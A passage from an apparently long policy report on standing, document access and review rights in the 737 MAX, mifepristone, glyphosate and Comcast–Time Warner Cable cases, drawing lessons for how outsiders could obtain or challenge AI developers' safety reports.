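In January 2021 the court refused to suspend the FAA's clearance of the MAX, and in March it dismissed FlyersRights' challenge for lack of standing. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Litigation News* (2021) reports that FlyersRights had not shown that the FAA's orders created "a clear and substantial increase in the risk of harm". The judges also held that the extra cost of avoiding MAX flights was not fairly traceable to those orders.

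FlyersRights could see the withheld test results only if it first established that the MAX was still dangerous, and those results were the most likely source of proof. Courts have a reason to be strict, because otherwise any airline passenger could challenge the approval of any aircraft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for early access to sensitive documents handles the problem better.

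In the summer of 2024, FlyersRights was still trying to get the files. *Our Recent Meeting with the FAA* (2024) lists the group's requests to the agency's deputy administrator, including that the FAA release the 2020 documents under protective orders to representatives of flight crews and passengers. The group also asked the FAA to make companies justify their secrecy claims and to let the person requesting a document respond to those claims.

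## The abortion pill case and who may sue over an approval

FlyersRights lost its challenge to the clearance of the 737 MAX because it did not have standing. Anyone who sues a federal agency over an approval must have standing, and the leading recent example is the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), about mifepristone, a drug used to end early pregnancies. Four medical associations and several doctors, all opposed to abortion, sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make it withdraw its approval of the drug or restore restrictions it had lifted. All nine justices held that the challengers could not sue, so the Court never considered whether the FDA had judged the drug's safety correctly.

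The FDA approves a drug when the manufacturer shows that it is safe and effective. The agency sometimes asks outside advisers to discuss an application in public, but unlike the nuclear regulator, it holds no hearing that an outsider can join as a party. For drugs with a new active ingredient, Congress now requires the FDA to post its review documents within 30 days after approval. An outsider's challenge therefore usually starts after the decision, with a petition to the FDA, a lawsuit or both.

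### Injury, causation and remedy

The US Constitution gives federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff needs a personal stake in the dispute, and it requires the plaintiff to show three things.

The plaintiff must have suffered an injury or be likely to suffer one soon. The injury can be physical or financial, or affect the plaintiff's property or constitutional rights, but it must be real and affect the plaintiff personally. A sincere belief that the government has broken the law is not enough. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant's conduct caused the injury or probably will, and a court must be able to remedy it, for example by cancelling a decision or awarding money. A plaintiff who can show causation can usually meet this last requirement too, since cancelling a decision normally ends the harm it causes.

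A company can easily prove causation when an agency forbids it to do something. Someone who objects to how the agency treated another company has a harder task, because they must show a predictable chain of events leading from the decision to their own injury, and that chain often depends on the choices of people outside the lawsuit. An agency that licensed AI models would therefore have more reason to fear a lawsuit for blocking a model than for approving one.

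### The doctors' arguments

The doctors did not prescribe or use mifepristone, and the FDA did not require them to do anything. They objected to the possible consequences of two sets of FDA changes. In 2016 the agency extended the drug's use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten, allowed nurse practitioners to prescribe it, cut the required visits from three to one, and stopped requiring prescribers to report nonfatal complications. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the one-visit requirement.

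The doctors first argued that more women would suffer complications and come to emergency rooms, where doctors might have to complete an abortion against their conscience. The government accepted that this would be a real injury. But federal law lets doctors refuse to take part in abortions, and the plaintiffs could not identify any doctor whom a hospital had forced to take part in one since 2000. The plaintiffs feared that a law on emergency treatment might override these protections, but the Court held that that law places no duties on individual doctors.

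The doctors' second argument was that treating complications would take them away from other patients, expose them to lawsuits and perhaps raise their insurance costs. The Court found little evidence for this, and thought the link between the FDA's actions and these harms too remote even if the evidence had been better. It noted that a doctor cannot challenge a higher speed limit just because it may bring in more crash victims, or a school football league just because more children may have concussions. If doctors could sue on this basis, they could challenge almost any drug approval, since virtually all drugs have side effects.

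The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, had taken a different view the year before in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine v. Food & Drug Administration* (2023). It relied on a form that patients sign, which warns that the drug sometimes fails and that a patient may then need surgery. From the form's percentages and the roughly five million women who had taken the drug, the judges calculated that between 100,000 and 350,000 had needed further treatment. They considered it statistically certain that some would come to the plaintiff doctors. This reasoning had some basis, but a large number of people harmed overall does not show that the FDA's changes increased the number reaching these doctors.

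The doctors also tried to sue on behalf of their patients. The Court said that even plaintiffs who may assert other people's rights must have suffered an injury themselves.

The ruling would make it hard to challenge an AI approval on grounds of general danger. Suppose a hospital's security team objected to the release of a model with strong hacking abilities because it expected more attacks. The team would be in a similar position to the emergency room doctors, and would also have to show that attackers would use this model rather than another. A hospital that had already been attacked with the model would have a much better claim, but by then the model would be in use.

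The Fifth Circuit itself took a strict view of standing in November 2026, when it dismissed challenges to a federal asbestos rule. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, unions and health groups thought the rule too weak and industry associations thought it too strict, but the court held that none of them had standing. General claims about greater exposure to asbestos did not prove a concrete and imminent injury, and the industry associations had wrongly assumed that their members' injuries were obvious. Sworn statements submitted after oral argument came too late. A group that challenges an agency directly in an appeals court should therefore file evidence of a particular member's injury with its opening brief.

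### An organisation's expenses

The medical associations also argued that the FDA had injured them as organisations. They had spent time and money on their own studies of mifepristone, on petitions to the FDA and on informing the public, which left less for other work. The Court answered that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to gather information and campaign against a decision, because otherwise any group could challenge any policy after spending a dollar opposing it.

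The associations relied on Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), in which a landlord had given false information about vacant flats to Black employees of a housing organisation. The lies interfered with the organisation's counselling service for people looking for homes. The Court compared the organisation to a shop that sues a manufacturer for supplying defective goods. The FDA had done nothing comparable to the medical associations, which were unhappy with the agency's policy and chose to spend money opposing it.

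Whether an AI safety group can sue in federal court depends on what it does besides campaigning. It cannot sue there over the staff costs of writing letters about late system cards. If it runs a public service rating models, it might have a claim against a developer that gave it false test results, because they would damage the service directly. California's courts have been more willing to let organisations sue over diverted staff time, but they were interpreting a state law.

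The Court also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue. It said that others might be able to challenge the FDA's changes, but that even if no one could, some questions belong to elected officials. This is a reasonable view of what courts are for, but it is less reassuring when officials have withheld the information voters would need to judge them.

### Petitions to the agency

Before suing over an FDA decision, a challenger normally has to ask the agency to reconsider it. The usual way is a citizen petition, which "any interested person" can file without showing an injury. The petitioner states what the FDA should do and why, and certifies that the petition includes any unfavourable information they know of. Others can add comments to the public file.

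The FDA is supposed to answer a petition within 180 days, but Schmitt and Malecha (2025), in *Escaping Petition Purgatory*, explain that it can meet the deadline with a tentative response saying it has not decided. Government inspectors found about 250 unresolved petitions in 1998, some from the 1970s, and Schmitt and Malecha found little sign of improvement. They say the FDA has no central, up-to-date way to track petitions and does not explain how it ranks them. A petitioner can ask a court to compel an answer that the agency has unreasonably delayed, but the court will not normally dictate the answer.

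The mifepristone petitions took far longer than 180 days:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | FDA approves mifepristone |
| 2002 | Associations petition the FDA to withdraw the approval |
| 29 March 2016 | FDA denies the petition and relaxes the conditions of use on the same day |
| March 2019 | Associations petition against the 2016 changes |
| April 2021 | FDA stops enforcing the in-person requirement during the pandemic |
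| 16 December 2021 | FDA denies almost all of the 2019 petition |
| 18 November 2022 | Associations and doctors sue |
| April 2023 | Texas judge suspends the approval, but higher courts keep the drug available |
| 13 June 2024 | Supreme Court rules that the plaintiffs lack standing |

Even so, a citizen petition offers more than the Midas Project's complaints to California's attorney general, who had no duty to reply. The FDA gives reasons in its final answer, which a court can review. But the petitioner still needs standing to seek that review, and the cost of writing the petition does not count as an injury.

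### The six-year limit

A person generally has six years to sue the federal government after the right to sue "first accrues". In the mifepristone case, the Fifth Circuit counted from the date the FDA denied each petition. The associations' right to challenge the original approval therefore ran out in March 2022, nearly eight months before they sued. Their challenge to the 2016 changes was on time because the FDA did not answer their second petition until December 2021.

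By responding slowly, the FDA prolonged its exposure to lawsuits. If it had denied the 2002 petition within 180 days, the six-year period for suing would have ended by 2009 at the latest. Schmitt and Malecha argue that the FDA's poor handling of the petitions gave the plaintiffs a chance to bring a scientific dispute before a judge. They want the agency to answer petitions faster and document its answers better, partly to protect its decisions in court.

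An agency's decision may injure someone long after it is made. The Supreme Court considered such a case in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), decided 18 days after the mifepristone case. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule capping the fees shops pay banks on debit card transactions. At least six federal appeals courts had held that the six-year limit for such challenges began when the agency acted, so the truck stop's time to sue would have run out before it opened. The Court held, six to three, that the six years begin when the agency's final action injures the plaintiff.

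The majority reasoned that a person cannot sue before being injured, so the right to sue cannot accrue until then. The Federal Reserve warned that agencies and businesses need decisions to become final. The majority replied that Congress could have written a different time limit. The dissenting justices feared a flood of lawsuits against old rules.

If a federal agency approved an AI model in 2028 and the approval first injured a company in 2035, the company could sue until 2041 under the general six-year limit. Congress could prevent this by setting a shorter period, like the 60 days for challenging a nuclear licence, that starts once the agency has both approved the model and published the safety documents. Corner Post does little for the doctors, because a later deadline helps only a plaintiff with an injury that a court recognises.

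### States as plaintiffs

Missouri, Idaho and Kansas tried to join the mifepristone case before the Supreme Court decided it, but the Court refused, according to the docket in Justia's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). States then took over the challenge, and Louisiana's case has gone furthest.

Louisiana sued the FDA in 2025 over the agency's 2023 decision to permanently end the in-person dispensing requirement for mifepristone. The state's two main alleged injuries are that prescribers elsewhere can evade its abortion ban by mailing the drug and that its Medicaid programme has paid tens of thousands of dollars as a result, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds mail access to abortion pill mifepristone for now*. The money allegedly went on emergency treatment, according to Talking Points Memo's *Four Years After Dobbs, Mifepristone Is Existentially Threatened*.

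In April 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana accepted that the state had standing. *Supreme Court allows telehealth and mail access to mifepristone for now* (Fritze and Cole, 2026) reports that he found the FDA's removal of the in-person rule arbitrary because the agency lacked adequate safety data, but left the removal in effect while the agency reviewed the drug. On 1 May the Fifth Circuit restored the rule nationwide. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 14 May without giving reasons, over the dissents of Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas.

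The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on 9 September. *Louisiana presses abortion-pill challenge before Fifth Circuit* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether Louisiana could blame the FDA for pills that other people mail into the state. Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* also describes tough questions about standing. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

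Louisiana's claim is stronger than the doctors' in one respect, because the state says it has already paid identifiable bills. However, those bills depend on choices that prescribers and patients make after the FDA's decision. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court let states sue because people would predictably avoid a census that asked about citizenship. Louisiana can argue that people will just as predictably get the pills by mail once the FDA allows it. But in United States v. Texas (2023), the Court warned that federal policies often affect state budgets indirectly, and that a claim based only on such effects is weaker.

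States have sometimes found it easier than other plaintiffs to sue over widespread dangers. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), a narrow majority of the Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to challenge the federal refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because the state was losing coastal land to the sea. A state might be a better plaintiff than a campaign group in a case about an AI approval, particularly if the state had already paid to repair public systems after an attack.

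### Missing information as an injury

An outsider who cannot prove that a product will hurt them may be able to sue over the missing document itself. The medical associations complained that the FDA was not properly collecting information about mifepristone. The Court noted that they had not claimed an informational injury or suggested that any federal law required the FDA to give the public this information on request. Two older cases show what a claim of informational injury requires.

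In Public Citizen v. Department of Justice (1989), advocacy groups sought the records of a lawyers' committee that advised the government on possible judges. They relied on a federal law that opens the meetings and papers of official advisory committees to the public. The Supreme Court held that the refusal to provide the records was itself an injury that let the groups sue, just as people denied records under the Freedom of Information Act need to show only the denial. This was true even though many other people could make the same complaint. The groups still lost, because the Court held that the law did not cover this committee.

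FEC v. Akins (1998) is even closer to the problem of a missing safety report. A group of voters believed that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, was legally a political committee and therefore had to publish its donors and spending. They complained to the Federal Election Commission, which dismissed the complaint. The Supreme Court allowed them to sue because they could not obtain information that would help them judge candidates and that, on their reading of the law, AIPAC had to make public. Courts usually presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce a law, but the election statute expressly allowed review.

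TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) limited when people can sue over information they were not properly given. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. When they asked for their files, it told them about the possible match in a separate letter that lacked the required summary of their rights. The Court held, five to four, that most of them could not sue over the letters because they had received the information, though in the wrong format, and had not shown that the format harmed them. The majority distinguished Public Citizen and Akins as cases about laws that entitle the whole public to information, but added that an informational injury with no adverse effects is not enough to sue.

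Lower courts disagree about how much harm this requires. In Campaign Legal Center v. Scott (2022), voting rights groups sued for Texas's records on voters it suspected of not being citizens. Federal law opens such records to the public, but the Fifth Circuit dismissed the suit because the groups had not shown how Texas's refusal harmed them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., asks instead whether the plaintiff has suffered the kind of harm that Congress wanted the disclosure to prevent.

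### A researcher's lawsuit

Suppose a federal law required every developer to publish a safety report when it released a frontier model, and a developer released a model without one. A researcher who studies whether AI models can help people make biological weapons asks for the report, gets no reply and sues the developer.

Her injury would be the lack of a document that the law entitles her to read. After TransUnion, she should also explain what she cannot do without it, such as finish a comparison of safeguards or advise a laboratory whether to use the model. If she paid for tests to replace the missing results, the bills would help show the effect of denying her the report. She would not be trying to spend her way into standing, because her claim would rest on her legal right to the report.

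A court would also consider the purpose of the law requiring the safety reports. In a 2017 case, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued to make a federal commission produce a privacy assessment before collecting voters' data. The appeals court in Washington held that the group had no informational injury, because Congress had required such assessments to protect the people whose data the government collects, not to inform campaigners. A developer would similarly argue that safety reports exist to make companies think carefully before a release. Congress could address that argument in advance by stating that the reports are also meant to let the public and independent researchers judge a model's risks.

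Causation would be simple, since the developer itself withheld the report and nobody else's choices were involved. A court could also remedy this by ordering publication. But if the developer had never assessed the model, a law that only required developers to publish the assessments they complete would leave the court nothing to order. The law should require developers to carry out the assessment, write the report and publish it by a fixed date.

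The researcher could not use this injury to have the model withdrawn. A plaintiff needs standing for each remedy, and taking the model off the market would not give her the report. Congress could make publication a condition of sale, but she would still have to persuade a judge that stopping sales was a suitable way to get the report published.

A thin report would be harder to challenge than a missing one. If the law listed specific contents, such as the results of each dangerous-capability test, a plaintiff could point to an omission and argue that she had been denied that information. If the law required only a "summary", as California's SB 53 does, the developer would say that her complaint was about quality or format, as in TransUnion.

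Even with standing, she would need a statute that lets her sue. SB 53 gives that power only to the attorney general, and federal courts rarely infer a private right to sue that Congress did not write into the law. The election law at issue in Akins offers a good model. Anyone can complain to the Federal Election Commission. If it dismisses the complaint or does nothing for 120 days, the complainant can go to court, and if the commission then ignores the court's ruling, the complainant can sue the violator directly. An AI law built this way would let an agency handle most complaints first, while letting complainants go to court if the agency dismissed or ignored them.

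Two smaller provisions would also help. The first would let plaintiffs recover their legal fees if the developer publishes the report during the lawsuit. A developer could publish shortly before the hearing, which would probably make a claim for an order to publish the report moot. The Freedom of Information Act has had a similar rule since 2007 for agencies that change their position during a lawsuit, and extending it to developers would make it less costly to sue a late one. Congress should also set a filing deadline. The six-year limit covers only suits against the government, and the usual limit for suing a company under a newer federal law is four years.

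State legislatures have more freedom than Congress to decide who may sue, because the Constitution's limits on standing do not bind state courts. California could let any resident sue in its own courts over a missing transparency report, without proving a personal injury. To reduce the risk of suits over trivial omissions, the legislature could require the resident to notify the company first and give it a few days to publish.

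## Glyphosate and the unpublished studies

Anyone who lives in the European Union can ask its institutions for a document and, if they refuse, go to court without proving that the refusal harmed them. In 2019 a Brussels resident and four members of the European Parliament used this right to win a case about company studies of glyphosate, the active substance in the weedkiller Roundup. That year the EU also changed its rules so that it publishes such studies while it is still assessing a product. Environmental groups have a separate right to ask the European Commission to review an approval, and can sue if it refuses. So far that right has not taken glyphosate off the market.

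### What only regulators could read

The EU approves a pesticide's active substance, and national governments then authorise the products that contain it. The manufacturer applies for EU approval with a dossier of studies it commissioned and paid for. One or more national authorities draft an assessment, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews it, and the Commission decides after a vote by the member states. Approvals expire, so manufacturers have to apply again to keep a substance on the market.

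Making companies pay for the tests spared taxpayers the cost but left the companies in control of the reports. Glyphosate's first approval took effect in July 2002 and was due to last ten years. The Commission extended it three times, partly because the renewal assessment was late. In March 2014 EFSA published a version of Germany's draft assessment. Outsiders could read officials' conclusions from the company studies, but not the studies themselves.

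In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. IARC had relied on publicly available information, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *European General Court toxicity and carcinogenicity studies glyphosate no longer confidential*. EFSA had also read unpublished studies. These might well have justified its conclusion, but independent scientists could not see them and so could not tell how far they explained the disagreement.

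### Two requests for documents

Regulation 1049/2001 gives people access to documents that the EU's institutions hold, and it also applies to EFSA. Applicants do not have to explain why they want a document. If the institution refuses, they can ask it to reconsider, and then sue.

In April 2014 Anthony Tweedale asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for two studies from the 1990s in which laboratories had given pregnant rabbits high doses of glyphosate through a tube. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019), German officials had used these studies to propose an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. They took the highest dose that caused no observed harm, 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and divided it by a safety factor of 100. Tweedale said public summaries of the studies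 were missing or lacked details of the protocols and results.

EFSA consulted the owners of the studies and refused to release them. It said that disclosure would reveal the owners' know-how and commercial strategy, and that the published draft assessment already met the public's need for information. In October 2017, three years into the lawsuit, it released the raw data and findings but withheld the methods sections and the annexes containing the protocols. EFSA argued that this was enough to check its conclusions. Scientists could redo the calculations, but they couldn't judge whether the laboratories had designed and run the experiments properly. Readers have the same problem with an AI system card that reports a score but not the test method.

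Burchi (2019) explains in *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information* that the four members of parliament, all from the Greens/EFA group, wanted the methods and results from 12 unpublished studies on cancer. EFSA again withheld parts. The manufacturers Monsanto and Cheminova supported the agency in the case that followed, Hautala v EFSA.

### The emissions rule

Under Regulation 1049/2001, an EU institution must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". Officials normally have to weigh the two interests against each other. But the Aarhus Regulation of 2006, which applies an international convention on environmental rights to EU institutions, removes that step for information that "relates to emissions into the environment". The public interest in disclosing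 such information automatically overrides commercial interests, so the institution can't refuse on commercial grounds.

EFSA argued that the rabbit studies were not about actual or foreseeable emissions. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, replied that farmers spray glyphosate on fields and that residues remain in plants, water and food. EFSA also argued that the studies measured the substance's dangerous properties and did not set permitted levels of emission. This argument was stronger because the higher court, the Court of Justice, had held in 2016 that a link to emissions is not enough by itself to require disclosure, since otherwise companies would have almost no protection for their secrets in environmental matters.

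The Court of Justice had also held in 2016 that the public must be able to check whether officials had assessed emissions and their effects correctly. The General Court relied on this when it annulled both refusals on 7 March 2019. The rabbits' doses were nothing like ordinary exposure, but officials had used the results to decide how much glyphosate people could safely eat. The court interpreted "emissions" broadly, but it is hard to see how anyone could check the daily intake limit without reading the experiments behind it.

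The court annulled two EFSA refusals to release particular studies, and EFSA had to reconsider those refusals in line with the judgments. Some of the winners suggested a broader effect. Greens/EFA's *ECJ ruling a victory in the fight for health* (2019) announced that EFSA had to publish "all studies around the cancer risks of glyphosate". FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019) quotes the agency as saying that the decision "provides orientation" to officials who interpret the access rules.

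Tweedale had waited almost five years, partly because EFSA had asked the court to pause the case until the Court of Justice decided two similar ones. The Commission had renewed glyphosate's approval in December 2017, 15 months before the judgment.

The emissions rule would be little use to someone seeking a developer's report on an AI model, because a model is not released into the environment as a pesticide is. The Commission would have to weigh the public interest against the developer's secrets, and the AI Act's confidentiality rule would strengthen the developer's case. A legislature that wanted similar disclosure for AI could write an equivalent rule for the tests that developers use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

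### Publishing the studies earlier

The EU opened up company studies through legislation rather than further lawsuits. In 2017 a citizens' petition, "Stop Glyphosate", asked the Commission to propose a ban and reform the approval procedure. The Commission rejected the ban but proposed a transparency law in April 2018. Negotiators agreed on it in February 2019, and it became Regulation 2019/1381 that June. The lawsuits had helped draw attention to the secret studies, but the glyphosate judgments came a few weeks after the February agreement, too late to explain the reform.

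The new rules apply to applications made since 27 March 2021. A company must notify EFSA of the title, scope, laboratory and dates of every study it commissions to support an application. Laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA, but those elsewhere must do so only if an agreement with their country provides for it. If a company leaves out a registered study or submits an unregistered one without a good reason, officials treat the application as invalid. The company can correct this and reapply, but normally faces a six-month delay.

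The register is meant to reveal studies that a company decides not to submit. In 2023, the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén examined 35 studies of pesticides' effects on the developing brain that manufacturers had given to American regulators, and found that European authorities had never received nine of them. A similar register for AI would list each dangerous-capability test when the developer commissioned it. Outsiders could then tell whether a developer had withheld a result or never run the test.

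Once officials accept an application as valid, EFSA publishes the dossier, except for passages the company wants to keep secret, and then asks the public whether other relevant studies exist. The company can claim secrecy only for certain kinds of information, such as production processes and commercial links, and must support each claim with evidence that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. Officials normally rule on the claims within ten weeks, and the company can ask for reconsideration and then sue. Even if a claim is valid, EFSA discloses the information if it is part of EFSA's conclusions and concerns foreseeable effects on health or the environment.

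Competitors can read a published study but can't use it to support their own applications while the law protects the data. This addresses well a company's fear that rivals will benefit from its expensive tests without paying for them. It would work less well for an AI developer's security concerns, because people who want to misuse a model don't need permission to use what they read.

There has been little time to see how the reform works. Approvals typically last at least ten years, and assessments are often late, so few pesticides can have gone through the whole process under the new rules. Glyphosate's latest renewal did not, because the manufacturers applied in December 2019, before those rules took effect. The reform also does little to open up the later stage in which governments discuss and vote on an approval. In 2021 the environmental law group ClientEarth asked the Commission for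 member states' positions on two other pesticides. The Commission refused, and the General Court ruled for the group only in March 2026 (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026, *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*).

### Asking the Commission to review itself

Reading the studies does not give an outsider the right to challenge the approval. The Plaumann test usually prevents campaign groups from suing, but the Aarhus Regulation lets them get around it by requesting an internal review.

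An environmental group can ask an EU institution to reconsider an administrative act that the group believes breaks environmental law. The group must be an independent non-profit whose main stated aim is protecting the environment, and must have existed and pursued that aim for more than two years. Since April 2023, other people have also been able to apply through a lawyer or a qualifying group. They must either show that the breach affects their own rights more directly than those of the general public, or gather at least 4,000 supporters from at least five member states, with 250 or more from each.

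The request must arrive within eight weeks of the act's adoption, notification or publication, whichever comes last. The Commission has up to 22 weeks after that period ends to reply. A refusal is a decision addressed to the group, so the group can challenge it in court. Until a reform in 2021, internal review covered only decisions about individual cases, which excluded the approval of an active substance because the courts treated it as a general rule. The Commission publishes the requests and its replies on its page *Requests for internal review*, whereas the AI Office treats complaints about AI models as confidential.

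The Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years in November 2023, after the member states failed to reach the necessary majority for or against. The renewal was published on 29 November, according to *Skarga wniesiona w dniu 26 września 2024 r* (2024), a Polish-language notice in the Official Journal of the European Union. The French group Antidote Europe and a coalition of six groups led by Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe each asked for a review on 24 January 2024, the last day of the eight weeks allowed for requests. The Commission refused on 26 June, the last day of the 22 weeks it had to respond.

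The groups therefore had eight weeks to write a scientific case against an assessment that had taken officials years. PAN Europe's *Next step*, which sets out the coalition's arguments, says officials never examined the long-term toxicity of the complete weedkiller, as opposed to glyphosate alone, and used insensitive statistical tests on animal cancer data. Outsiders can dispute the choice of test only if the data are available. PAN Europe had also used an access request to obtain letters in which neurotoxicity experts warned officials of possible links to Parkinson's disease.

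According to EFSA's *Technical and scientific assistance on the internal review*, the Commission asked EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency to examine the groups' scientific arguments. These agencies know the evidence best, but they were also judging criticism of their own work, so internal review relies heavily on the court review that follows.

### The challenge to the renewal in court

The General Court dismissed Antidote Europe's case on 4 November 2026 as partly inadmissible and partly unfounded. The group had argued that the renewal of glyphosate's approval relied improperly on animal tests and ignored the danger of cancer, and that the Commission had not addressed its points. European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?* explains that a group can challenge only the Commission's refusal to review the approval, and can't introduce grounds or evidence that were not in its original request.

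Under this rule, a group whose request rests mainly on IARC's classification cannot produce further studies in court after the Commission has dismissed the classification as insufficient. The judges' reason is that a group could otherwise submit a token request and save its real case for court, making the review pointless. But the Commission can take 22 weeks to find weaknesses in a request that the group had eight weeks to write. A fairer rule would let the group answer new points in the Commission's reply with new evidence.

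Some groups have won, as in December 2025, when the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission over another pesticide, cypermethrin. According to PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*, the Commission must explain in detail why it renews a substance despite critical concerns raised by EFSA, and cannot rely on precautions not shown to be realistic. Groups therefore have a better chance when the EU's own experts have identified a problem.

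A second victory concerned glyphosate. In December 2022 the Commission extended the old approval for a year because it was about to expire before officials had finished their assessment. The Commission may do this only when the delay is beyond the applicant's control. In November 2025 the General Court ruled against the Commission in a case brought by a German foundation that campaigns for bees. According to Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026), the Commission must check whether late or incomplete data from the manufacturers may have caused a delay, and must not extend approvals automatically.

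This makes a company that is late with a document bear some of the consequences, because its approval may lapse. An AI developer that releases a model before its safety report has no approval to lose. However, the ruling on glyphosate came almost two years after the extension had ended. When Aurelia called on the Commission to act on the judgment, the Commission replied that the later ten-year renewal had made a review unnecessary. Although no review could undo spraying that happened in 2023, the court had already held that Aurelia still had an interest in one, and the EU treaty requires institutions to comply with judgments against them. Aurelia sued again on 16 September 2026, this time for failure to act.

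The cases over glyphosate had reached these stages by early December 2026:

| Challenger | Decision | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Aurelia Stiftung | One-year extension, 2022 | Won in November 2025; new lawsuit in September 2026 |
| Antidote Europe | Ten-year renewal, 2023 | Lost on 4 November 2026 |
| Agir pour l'Environnement and allies | Ten-year renewal, 2023 | Hearing in April 2026; awaiting judgment at the end of October |
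| PAN Europe and five other groups | Ten-year renewal, 2023 | Lawsuit filed in December 2024; no hearing date as of November 2025 |
| Aurelia Stiftung | Ten-year renewal, 2023 | Lawsuit filed |

In *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026), Agir pour l'Environnement complained that it had been waiting 26 months since filing its case. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, has sided with the Commission in several of these cases. Glyphosate remains approved until December 2033.

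Future challengers may have fewer decisions to contest. The Commission wants to approve some pesticides with no time limit because it has a backlog of assessments. The European Parliament has put off its vote until early 2027, according to an AFP report in Boursorama, *Pas "d'éternité" pour les pesticides* (2026). Without an expiry date, a manufacturer would not have to file a renewal dossier for EFSA to publish, and outsiders would not get a new eight-week window at renewal. The Commission can reopen an approval when new evidence appears, but it would decide when.

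## The Comcast merger and the late documents

Officials extended glyphosate's approval while they waited for late data, so the delay kept the weedkiller on sale. But a delay holds up a company that needs permission before it can act. In February 2014 Comcast, the largest American cable television company, agreed to buy Time Warner Cable, the fourth largest pay-TV provider, for $45 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to approve the transfer of Time Warner Cable's radio, satellite and telephone licences. When documents arrived late or outsiders couldn't read them, the FCC stopped counting the days towards its own deadline.

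### Petitions to deny

Under the Communications Act of 1934, the FCC may approve a transfer only if it serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", and the companies have to prove that it does. An outsider can oppose the transfer with a petition to deny, which must explain the petitioner's interest and support its factual claims with a sworn statement. The interest need not be commercial. In 1966 a federal appeals court let a church group represent a television station's viewers in opposing the renewal of its licence. Campaign groups such as Free Press and the Greenlining Institute petitioned against the Comcast deal, as did Netflix and the satellite broadcaster DISH.

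Comcast and Time Warner Cable applied to the FCC for approval of their merger on 8 April 2014. The FCC's *Commission Seeks Comment on Applications of Comcast Corporation, Time Warner Cable Inc* (2014), published on 10 July, gave outsiders until 25 August to file. The companies had until 23 September to answer, and the outsiders had until 8 October to reply. The notice also started a 180-day clock for the decision, but the clock isn't binding and the FCC often exceeds it.

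Outsiders who only filed comments could also read the confidential files, but they generally could not ask the FCC to reconsider its decision or appeal to a court. A group that might want to sue therefore had to file a petition. Texas made the mistake of only commenting on the nuclear waste storage site.

Outsiders had to raise all their issues in their first filing. After the last deadline, they could add an issue only if they showed good cause and filed within 15 days of discovering a new fact. This was a narrower version of the fresh filing period in nuclear licensing.

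### Who could read the files

The FCC set the rules on access to documents in a protective order four days before the companies applied, and later amended it several times. Under the *Second Amended Modified Joint Protective Order* (2014), a participant's in-house lawyers could read "confidential" material if they took no part in its business decisions. Only outside lawyers, outside consultants and their staff could read "highly confidential" material. A company could use that label only for ten listed kinds of information, and only with approval from FCC staff. One of the ten was "detailed technical performance data and test results", which would cover much of an AI developer's safety file.

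The order excluded anyone involved in "competitive decision-making". This meant helping to make or advising on the relevant business decisions of a client that competed or did business with the owner of the information. So DISH's outside lawyers could study Comcast's pricing plans, but DISH's executives could not. The order treated a non-commercial group's own lawyers and experts as outsiders, so a charity did not have to hire a law firm to see the files.

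Each reader signed a form promising to use the material only in this case and certifying that they were not involved in competitive decision-making. Readers who also worked for a lobbying or advocacy organisation promised not to use the information in that role. The FCC posted the signed forms online, and the owner of the information had three business days to object. Anyone who broke the rules risked a fine, a ban from practising before the FCC, or loss of access to files in future cases.

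Readers who relied on secret material filed their full argument under seal and a redacted copy for the public. Lawyers could use the secret material to give their clients general advice, but could not reveal it. The director of a campaign group might therefore have to decide, without knowing the best evidence against a merger, whether to keep fighting it.

The FCC had used similar orders since 1998. AT&T, which often had to hand over its own secrets, told the agency that it knew of no misuse in 20 years. Washington Legal Foundation (2015), a group that supports business in court, notes that improper disclosures had occurred very rarely, and that one document was still on the internet despite efforts to retrieve it. A leak of instructions for bypassing an AI model's safeguards could do much more damage than a leak of a cable company's prices, so an AI regulator would have reason to keep such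 details on a secure computer even for readers who had signed confidentiality agreements.

### Four pauses

The FCC's *Comcast Time Warner Cable MB Docket 14-57*, the agency's web page for the case, records four occasions on which it stopped the clock:

| Date stopped | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2014 | Incomplete answers and new analysis from the companies | Clock still stopped on 22 October |
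| 22 October 2014 | Dispute over outsiders' access to programming contracts | Restarted 3 December |
| 22 December 2014 | Late documents from Time Warner Cable | Restarted 12 January 2015 |
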